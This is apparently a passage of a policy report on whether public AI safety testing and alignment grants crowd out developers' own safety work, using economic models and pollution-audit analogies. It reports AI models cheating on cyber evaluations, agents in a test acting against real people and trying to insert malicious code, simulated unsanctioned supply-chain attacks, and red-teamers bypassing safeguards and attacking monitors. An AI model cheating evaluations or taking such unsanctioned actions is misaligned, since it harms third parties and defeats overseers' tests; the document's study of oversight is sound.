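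A developer could also mistake a passed test for proof of safety. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous ability, and a short test reveals it in six cases out of ten. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and the test catches 60 of them, so 40 of the 940 that pass are dangerous. A pass lowers the chance of danger from 10 percent to about 4 percent. If the harm would cost the developer $1bn, the expected loss after a pass is still about $43m. A further internal test that caught half of the remaining cases would be worth about $21m, but a developer that took the pass as proof of safety wouldn't run it.

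Short tests miss things. In its 2026 work on AI agents, AISI found that standard tests understate what a model can do if they limit how much computing it may use, so a model that passes under one limit may not pass under a higher one.

Public tests can also come too late. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that a model can cause harm before release, if employees misuse it, thieves steal it or it takes harmful actions inside the company. Anthropic gave its staff wide access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems. A public test just before release would have come too late to replace that check.

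A developer could also cite a public test in its publicity or in court, where it could tell a jury that it gave the model to government experts and fixed the problems they found. This might persuade a court even though AISI doesn't certify models, and if it did, the developer would gain less by testing further. But, as with audit reports in California, a victim could also use the institute's findings against a developer that had ignored them.

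Public testing may reassure customers more easily than courts. Raconteur's *What the UK's AI Security Institute means for buyers, not builders* suggests that some buyers first thought the institute would show them which models had passed through government checks, and reminds them that they still have to do their own. The institute never offered to approve models, but few buyers are likely to have read its founding papers. If buyers stop questioning developers about safety because a public body has examined the model, market discipline weakens and developers lose one reason to test.

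### How public tests could lead to more private work

Like the plant survey, a test that finds a fault makes repairs more productive by showing the developer what to fix. Xander Davies leads a team at AISI that attacks models to find their weaknesses. He told the New York Times, in an article carried by the Indian Express, that his team had got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The institute gives such findings to the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back. Davies said the companies and his team work together to strengthen the systems.

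AISI has also begun to test developers' own checks. In July 2026 it described attacking the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their AI systems. Developers cannot easily treat this work as a replacement for their own safety effort, because it tests that effort as well as the model. If a company had stopped monitoring, AISI would have no monitors to test. The same month, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which gives developers a reason to recheck their own scores.

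Finally, AISI gives away its tools. Inspect, which it made public in 2024, is free software for running tests on AI models. AISI has since released other parts of its testing system, and encourages organisations to build their own version. If a testing system would save a small developer $2m, the developer won't build one for $3m, but will if free software cuts the cost to $1m. The largest developers already have such systems, so they gain less. Sharing software also has a risk. If an error in it hides a dangerous ability, the developer and the institute may both miss it, and their matching results will look more reassuring than they should.

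### What inspectors and auditors have done elsewhere

Nobody has measured how public testing changes what AI developers spend on their own tests. The closest comparison comes from studies of pollution control, because factories, like AI developers, know more about their own risks than the officials who check them.

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied an American programme that reduces penalties for companies that report their own environmental violations. They found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently been inspected or faced other enforcement. This suggests that public checks increase at least one kind of self-policing. But reporting a violation is different from preventing one, and a factory that expects another inspection may report only what the inspector would find anyway.

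Their second study, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), is more relevant to the question. It examines how well American industrial facilities kept their promises to police themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or already had a poor record. Short and Toffel conclude that self-policing can't replace ordinary enforcement.

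The facilities answered to regulators that could punish them, whereas AISI cannot punish developers. It can embarrass a developer or alarm a minister, which may be enough to influence a company that cares about its reputation. But the result for facilities with poor records is discouraging, because it suggests that voluntary testing may do the most for developers that already test well.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 factories. About half, picked at random, no longer chose their auditors. Those auditors got a fixed fee from a central fund, and independent teams repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, the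 auditors also earned more for being accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit on particulates, but repeated measurements showed that 59 percent did. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a limit. The factories then reduced their pollution, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. So more honest outside checks led firms to do more themselves. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't separate the effects of who chose the auditor, who paid, and the chance that somebody would repeat the measurement.

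AISI avoids half of the problem in Gujarat because developers don't pay it, so it loses no income by reporting bad news. But it needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. An institute that fears losing access has some reason to be gentle with developers, and losing access to Mythos 5.1 will have reminded AISI that access can end, whatever the reason for that decision.

### Three models and their public tests

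System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, describe some of the developers' own tests. Comparing these with the institute's tests of the same models gives a rough idea of whether developers have left whole subjects to the public tester.

| Model | Developer's own tests | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Two hacking benchmarks and a test on the Firefox browser | Hacking puzzles and simulated attacks on whole networks |
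| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Cyber capability rating, tests for misbehaviour | Simulations of unsanctioned attacks |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Cyber evaluations | None before release |

Anthropic ran its own tests of Mythos Preview for hacking, biological weapons and misbehaviour, and also gave the model to outside groups, including government bodies. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* overlaps with some of these tests. It includes puzzles in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden data, and the model solved 73 percent of the expert-level ones. AISI also tested the model on a simulated attack on a company network, which has no heading of its own among Anthropic's in-house cyber tests. The attack takes 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. The model completed it in three of ten attempts.

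This gap may exist because AISI added a test that Anthropic would never have built, or because Anthropic left out such a test when AISI already had one. Simulated networks are expensive to build, so sharing one would be sensible. AISI also noted that its networks lacked active defenders and that it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. A developer that relied on this test alone couldn't answer that question either.

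OpenAI concluded by itself that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity (*Safety overview*, 2026). The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers tests of whether the model misbehaves, including a "honeypot" that gives it an opportunity to do so. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of failures in these tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

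AISI later reported, on 28 September, that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The Next Web (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, gives the rate as 29.2 percent of runs, against 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. OpenAI and AISI both worked on this subject, and AISI's tests clearly added something. A third assessment, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) by the private testing company Irregular, found that the model could exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but could not break into fully hardened ones.

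Mythos 5.1 comes closest to a case without the British tester. Anthropic still reported its own cyber evaluations and described the model as among its strongest. It also cited METR's outside tests of a sister model as consistent with its view of another risk, which shows how readily a company cites outside tests in public. But American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic wasn't testing alone.

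For both Mythos Preview and Astra, the developer tested the same broad subject as the institute. Anthropic also ran cyber tests on Mythos 5.1, even though the institute had no access to it before release. None of the three cases shows a developer leaving cybersecurity to the government. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show what the developers would have done without public testing. A company could keep every heading in its system card while spending half as much on the work under each one. Or it might spend more than it otherwise would because it expects the institute to check. Finding out would require figures for testing budgets and staff from before and after public testing began, preferably from a developer whose access to public testers changed for reasons unrelated to its models.

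### When the test itself causes harm

In July 2026 AISI discovered that agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer stopped it. AISI found no resulting harm.

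Both sides had contributed. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. Some of its instructions wrongly suggested that the task had no permitted solution, and it had no monitoring designed to follow the test in real time. But nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. Anthropic accepted that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

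In one respect, AISI relied on developers' safety work, which resembles substitution in reverse. The institute had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people, and explained that the need for such an instruction had not been clear with models whose developers had trained them to behave well.

Private testers have had similar accidents. In incidents that came to light in 2026, models that a contractor was testing for a developer got into real companies' systems. Each party can plausibly expect the other to keep the model contained, because the developer makes the model and decides to have it tested, while the contractor builds the test and is better placed to notice when something goes wrong.

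Suppose a better-isolated test environment would cost $1.2m and prevent $2m of expected harm. If the developer and the contractor each expect to pay half of any damages, the environment would save each of them only $1m, which is less than it costs, so neither buys it. A contract that made one of them pay for all the harm would solve this, provided that party could afford it. A small contractor might be unable to pay, which is a reason to make the developer bear the loss and let it insist on better isolation. If a public body ran the test, the state could end up paying for the harm, and the developer would have less reason to ask how the test works.

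The incidents also interrupted outside testing. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. Anthropic also paused some external cyber evaluations. A developer that had dropped its own cyber tests would have had a gap in its testing during these pauses.

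Anthropic appears to have done more of its own testing afterwards. eWeek describes a newer company assessment in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80 percent for an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic was reviewing its own incidents at the time, so AISI's discovery was at most one of the causes.

### Embedded evaluators, the White House accord and audit laws

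In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could address the timing problem by examining a model, and the company's own tests of it, long before release. Their work should add to internal testing, but it could also replace some of it if managers treated the evaluators as extra staff and cut their own teams. The Gujarat experiment suggests settling early who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and whether anyone repeats their work.

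The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September covers internal controls, an external auditor to review them and a committee of each company's board. On paper, it adds to the companies' internal testing. An internal audit team could strengthen these checks by telling the board when testers have skipped something. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that let its controls lapse would risk little more than embarrassment.

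Illinois has gone further with a law on audits of AI developers. Whether an audit law adds to internal testing depends mostly on what the auditor examines. If the auditor checks that a developer ran the tests it promised and acted on the results, the developer has more to lose by dropping a test. A developer can do only the testing it needs to pass if the auditor instead runs a separate set of tests and issues a pass. Checking the developer's own tests is also cheaper, because the auditor doesn't have to rebuild the testing system, but it can miss a danger that nobody at the company thought to test for.

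The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, leans towards the first kind. It would make the largest developers hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that a checker has a financial reason to be lenient if its customer can replace it, which is the problem the Gujarat auditors illustrate. Connecticut is trying a related scheme, in which up to five approved organisations can issue certificates that help a company in court. Developers there have even more reason to look for a lenient checker, because the certificate is worth money.

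LawAI would rather require developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer that misjudged a developer would lose its own money. A government that preferred to keep audits could assign the auditors itself and pay them from a fund that every developer contributed to. No developer could then save money by finding a more lenient auditor.

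## Public AI safety research and developers' own research

A test can show that a model deceives its users, but making the model honest may require a method that nobody has invented yet. Governments have begun to fund research into such methods. Much of the money goes to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend.

### Why governments pay for it

A developer that pays for safety research usually can't keep the benefit to itself. Suppose a reliable way to detect deception would cost $40m to develop and would save each of four developers $25m in expected losses. The method would be worth $100m to the four together, but none would spend $40m to save itself $25m. If the government pays, all four can use the result.

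Developers can also share the cost of safety research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10m that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists have supported since late 2023.

If the method cost only $20m, any one of the four would gain by paying for it alone, and a public grant might only save that developer the money, so it matters which research the government funds. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) advises public funders to favour work that does a lot to reduce large-scale risks and comparatively little to make AI systems more useful. Developers already have strong reasons to make their systems useful, but weaker reasons to reduce large risks, because others would bear much of the harm, competitors are pressing them, and it is hard to measure whether a disaster has become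 less likely. Where developers were doing little to reduce a risk, public money displaces little private effort, as with the plant whose owner bore only a quarter of the loss.

### The public programmes of 2025 and 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a global fund for alignment research called the Alignment Project. According to AISI's *How to apply*, the fund opened on 30 July 2025 with just over £15m. By February 2026 it had grown to £27m. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. One project is building an AI system that proposes hypotheses and checks them in plain language, so that people can follow its reasoning. Another applies the economics of incentives to controlling AI systems.

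Government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia support the UK AI alignment project, along with philanthropists, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI gave £5.6m, about a fifth of the total. If that money came out of OpenAI's own alignment budget, the contribution didn't change total spending on alignment. An OpenAI vice-president told Computer Weekly that the support "complements our internal alignment work" (Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*), which suggests that the money was extra but doesn't establish it.

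OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* proposes that developers do the research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders explore theories that may not fit any company's plans. If both sides keep to this division, their work will overlap little. But OpenAI also says that developers have no comparative advantage in many kinds of research, and a developer could most easily drop those kinds once somebody else was paying for them.

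A developer that relied on publicly funded safety research in place of its own would be taking a risk. In February the AI Security Institute (AISI) said it would open another funding round in the summer. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants.

Britain has other programmes too. AISI's Challenge Fund, worth £5m according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, gives universities and non-profits up to £200,000 per project. AISI's Systemic Safety Grants support 20 projects on how AI could disrupt things like power grids and financial markets. ARIA, a public research agency, funds specialists in mathematical proof and related fields through its Safeguarded AI programme (ARIA's *Funded projects*).

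In *Grants*, the AI Security Institute asks Challenge Fund applicants for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This guards against paying universities for work they would have done anyway, but a grant could still displace a developer's research, since a professor can truthfully say that a project needs the grant even when a company is about to start a similar one.

These sums are small next to developers' budgets. The £27m is about $36m at OpenAI's exchange rate. Anthropic spent $8.95bn on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*, or about $36m every 18 hours. The grants can't have replaced much of what developers spend. Their results could replace more, because every developer can use a good method once it is published.

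### What a developer might do with free research

Suppose a developer has 100 safety researchers, with 40 working on detecting deception and 60 on making the model follow instructions. A public programme then publishes a deception detector so good that the developer needs only 10 people to adapt it.

The developer might move the other 30 researchers to building more powerful models. This substitution would appear in the developer's accounts if it published them. As with the tank inspectors, the substitution does little harm if the public detector is better than what those researchers would have produced.

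The developer might instead count all 100 as safety while moving the 30 to instruction-following, which customers will pay for. The budget and headcount would look the same. This is easy because the same methods often serve both purposes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Guest and colleagues note that researchers have used it both to improve summaries and to make models refuse harmful requests. The move may still reduce some risks, but not necessarily the ones the public money was meant to address.

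The developer might instead keep its researchers on their current work and release its next model sooner, because the detector has made release safer. Safety researchers call this risk compensation. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which a model is safe enough for its developer to gain from releasing it but not safe enough for society to gain.

Suppose a model would bring $5bn in benefits, of which the developer would get $2bn. A catastrophe would cost $100bn, of which the developer would bear $10bn.

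| Chance of catastrophe after release | Developer's expected gain from release | Does it release? | Society's expected gain from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$1bn | No | −$25bn |
| 10% | $1bn | Yes | −$5bn |
| 3% | $1.7bn | Yes | $2bn |

The developer releases the model if the chance is below 20 percent, but society gains only if it is below 5 percent. Research that lowers the chance from 30 to 10 percent makes the model much safer but costs society $5bn, because the developer then releases it. Research that lowers the chance to 3 percent is worth $2bn to society.

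The result depends on what the developer would have done without the research. If the government already covered half of the developer's loss, the developer would release the model even if the chance of a loss were 30 percent. Research that lowered that chance to 10 percent would then reduce society's expected loss by $20bn.

Guest and colleagues suggest licences that would let a regulator block a release in the valley. They also warn that safety research can speed up the development of stronger models. More useful models bring in more money to develop the next one, and one team said that research into how models reason internally had helped it build a model that could handle longer texts. Guest and colleagues still expect public alignment research to do much more good than harm if funders take care.

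### Subsidies that make developers less safe

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that compete for a prize. Each buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everybody's total performance, and a disaster destroys the prize for all of them. A developer that spends Xₛ on safety and Xₚ on performance gets

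performance p = B·Xₚ^β

safety s = A·Xₛ^α / p^θ

where s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. An s of 9 means nine chances in ten. A and B measure how productive safety and performance spending are, α and β measure how quickly extra spending pays off, and θ measures how much harder a more powerful system is to make safe.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, θ is 2, and cheaper computing power leads a developer to double both kinds of spending. Safety then falls by 29 percent, so odds of 9 become 6.4. If θ were 0.5 instead, safety would rise by 19 percent. In general, when developers are identical, cheaper computing power reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β.

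A subsidy for one developer works differently because it also changes the race. If the subsidy is very large, rivals can't compete, so the developer that gets it can win easily while being very safe. A moderate subsidy can make everybody less safe, because the developer spends some of it on performance and its rivals reduce their safety effort to keep up.

Favouring the more careful developer doesn't reliably avoid this. Jensen and colleagues find that when only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to help the developer that thinks safety is harder to achieve, but only if the two developers disagree a lot about how hard it is. If one developer is more careful because it expects to lose more from a disaster, helping its reckless competitor is often better. A secure lead gives the reckless developer less reason to skimp on safety, while the careful one won't skimp much anyway.

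These patterns come from solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, so they are not proven to hold in every case. A large subsidy would also work less well if developers valued better performance for its own sake as well as for winning.

A developer can use subsidized computing power as it likes, whereas free safety research would raise A for every developer. Under the same formulas, suppose two identical developers each have a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, with α and β at 0.5 and θ at zero. If a public discovery doubles A, each cuts its safety spending by 32 percent and raises its performance spending by 8 percent, because the prize is now more likely to survive. The chance that at least one of them causes a disaster falls from 19 to 12 percent. It would have fallen to 10 percent if neither had changed its spending.

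Crowding out does occur in this example, but it removes less than a quarter of the benefit. If each developer instead began with only a one-in-three chance of avoiding a disaster, the same discovery would lead both to nearly double their safety spending. A developer gains little from being careful when its rival will probably ruin them both, and the discovery increases that gain by making the rival safer too.

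### When somebody else must finish the work

Many companies adapt a general AI model from an upstream developer and sell the result. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines what happens when the law sets a minimum level of safety for these downstream companies but not for the upstream developer.

Suppose each point of safety in the finished product brings in $8m, which the two companies split equally (in the paper, they bargain over the split). A company pays x² million dollars to add x points of safety.

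| Rule | Upstream adds | Downstream adds | Final safety | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 | $12m | $12m |
| Finished product must reach 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | $14m | $1.75m |
| Model must reach 4 and finished product 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | $16m | $16m |

With no rule, each company adds safety until another point would cost more than its $4m share of the revenue. If a rule sets a minimum safety level of 3.5, the upstream developer knows that the downstream company must bring the product up to that level however unsafe the model is. By doing no safety work, the developer saves $4m and loses only $2m of revenue, so the product ends up less safe than it would be without the rule.

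The last row shows why Laufer and colleagues favour strong standards for both companies. Each company's safety work benefits the other, but without a rule, neither considers that benefit when deciding how much to do. A rule that binds both commits each to doing more.

The law in this model requires a company to do the work, but a public programme could have the same effect. If a government promised to bring every AI model up to 3.5 points, a developer would have little reason to start. If the government instead added two points to every AI model, regardless of how many it already had, the developer in this example would still add its own two, because it would earn as much from each extra point as before.

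*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) also models one upstream developer, but with several downstream companies that compete with each other. The downstream companies pay for any accidents, and the developer benefits from safety only by charging more for a safer model, so it may invest too little. Suppose $12m of safety training would save five downstream companies $4m each. If bargaining gives the developer half of the $20m saving, it would earn back only $10m, so it doesn't do the training. Downstream companies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a company with fewer accidents can take sales from its competitors.

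In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard raises safety investment whichever level it applies to, and weak regulation doesn't backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' model to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Timing probably matters too, because in their model the companies agree how to split the revenue before the developer does any safety work, whereas in Tsoy's they agree the fee afterwards, so a developer that has made compliance cheaper can charge for it. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, which a downstream company could not pay for.

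### Racing and pacing

Public research might also change how fast developers work. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how quickly to make their AI more capable, while outsiders advance safety at a fixed rate. If the more capable company's AI gets ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

When the risk is low, the companies race. When it is high, they pace themselves, advancing only as fast as safety does. In between, either can happen, depending on what each expects of the other. Faster safety progress makes pacing more likely because it costs less. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed, and suppose both companies' profits grow by 10 percent a year when both race. If the risk is constant whenever they are ahead of safety, two equal companies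 earn at least as much from pacing as from racing forever when the yearly hazard is at least

(1 − g) · 10 percent

The hazard has to be at least 7.5 percent a year if safety advances at a quarter of their top speed, but only 2.5 percent if it advances at three quarters of that speed.

Two companies may race even when both would prefer to pace, because neither wants to be the only one that slows down. Fudenberg and Koh find that this can happen even if safety advances almost as fast as the companies can advance. Pacing is also harder to sustain when companies can hide new models for a while, since one can build a lead before the other responds.

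Once both companies are pacing, they face no risk of disaster, so faster public research lets them develop faster without making them safer. The companies in this model do no safety research themselves, so the model can't show whether public research would reduce companies' own efforts.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much speed matters compared with safety spending. When three developers race, they put half of their computing power into making AI more capable and 5 percent into safety. They get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. If a common rule held all three to the speed that was best for them jointly, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent. If they kept racing but had to put 25 percent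 of their computing power into safety, the chance of catastrophe would be 53.6 percent.

Extra safety spending does so little in Gan's analysis partly because Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the rest has diminishing returns, so five times the computing power makes learning only about 62 percent faster. The 75 percent figure is also an assumption, taken from an AI Futures Project scenario. On these figures, a developer that used public safety research as a reason to speed up could easily undo the research's benefit.

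| Model | What changes from outside | What developers choose | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Price of computing power | Safety and performance spending | A moderate subsidy can reduce safety |
| Laufer and colleagues | Minimum standards | Safety and performance | A weak downstream standard can reduce safety |
| Tsoy | Minimum standards | Safety spending | Standards raise safety spending |
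| Fudenberg and Koh | Speed of safety progress | Speed of development | Faster progress favours pacing |
| Gan | Common limit on capability research | Speed of development | A common limit reduces risk far more than extra safety spending |

The models give different answers largely because they cover different kinds of help and different choices. In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers can spend the help on performance, whereas the threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model can only improve safety. The answers also depend on how much developers lose in a disaster. Tsoy treats accidents as ordinary business expenses, while a disaster in the racing models takes everything the companies have, which gives even selfish companies a reason to slow down. None of the five models has a government paying for safety research while developers choose both their own safety spending and when to release.

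### What is known about developers' spending

In 2025 the International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, found no direct studies of how much developers invest in safety. Anthropic has since reported that during a sample week in July 2026, safety received 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development, and 12 percent of the part that went to AI-driven research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

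If Anthropic spent a quarter of its $8.95bn computing and infrastructure bill for the first half of 2026 on research (the fraction is a guess), 6 percent of that research spending would be about $134m. That is nearly four times the size of the whole Alignment Project.

The figures don't show whether Anthropic responds to public research. They cover one week in July 2026, a year after the Alignment Project opened, and there is no earlier figure to reveal a trend. The newspaper also didn't report what Anthropic counted as safety. If training a model to follow instructions counts, a developer could report spending a large share of its computing power on safety without doing much about catastrophic risks. Measuring computing power also leaves out salaries, and some safety work needs many people but little computing power.

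Anthropic's draft prospectus for its stock market listing said that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled staff, but did not disclose how much the company spends on it. When OpenAI announced its grant, it said it invests heavily in alignment but gave no budget or headcount.

Gan's 5 percent is an assumption, not another measurement. It also isn't comparable with Anthropic's 6 percent, because it is a share of all computing power, including what customers use. As a share of research computing alone, it would be about 9 percent.

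A developer can also have reasons to report high safety spending to some audiences and low spending to others. Regulators and the public may want to see high spending, while investors may worry that it slows the company down. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the public prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. Figures in a blog post and a prospectus may therefore differ even if the developer is honest in both.

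### A study that could detect crowding out

A study would need quarterly data on each developer's safety staff, computing power and spending since at least early 2024, well before the Alignment Project opened. Developers would have to divide the data by subject, using the same definitions throughout, so that a shift from research on detecting deception to research on following instructions would be visible. They should also list grants to outsiders, such as OpenAI's £5.6m, separately. Company records could supply much of this, and an outside auditor could check whether managers had relabelled other work as safety.

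A simple comparison of developers' spending before and after the project's launch on 30 July 2025 would mostly measure the growth of the industry. Comparing developers with each other wouldn't help much either, because all of them can read the published research. Anthropic and Amazon also backed the project from the start, so they knew about it before the public did.

Comparing research subjects would be better than comparing companies. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, so the other 41 were good enough to be seriously considered. If developers' own work grew more slowly on the funded subjects than on the unfunded ones, the grants may have displaced some of it. The British study of charities that applied for lottery grants made a similar comparison. The fairest comparison would use only proposals that scored just above or below the funding cutoff, although there would be few of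 them.

Suppose developers had an average of 10 researchers on each subject before the launch, and two years later had 11 on each funded subject and 14 on each rejected one. The difference of three could overstate how many researchers each grant displaced, because developers may have moved staff from funded subjects to rejected ones. Each such move would have widened the gap by two without changing the total number of safety researchers. The study would therefore also have to measure total safety staff and how many people moved to work with commercial value.

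The timing of cuts would help to show why developers reduced their own research. A developer that cut its work soon after the launch would be relying on research that didn't exist yet, while one that cut it after a project published a useful result would be replacing its own work with something it could examine. Because the 60 projects will publish at different times, some other event, such as a new model or a security incident, is less likely to explain all the cuts.

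To find out whether developers use public research to release models sooner, the study would also need to know when each model was ready for testing, when it was released, and how much risk the developer estimated remained. If models were released sooner at the same level of risk, that would mean developers had used the extra safety to save time instead of to reduce risk. This would be the hardest part to measure, because there are few major releases and developers have an interest in reporting low risk.

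The average grant is only about £450,000, which might pay for a few researchers for a year, so a study might not detect a response from developers even if there was one. A larger programme would be a better test. AISI could also fund all the strongest proposals and choose at random among those it considered equally good, which would make the funded and rejected subjects comparable from the start.
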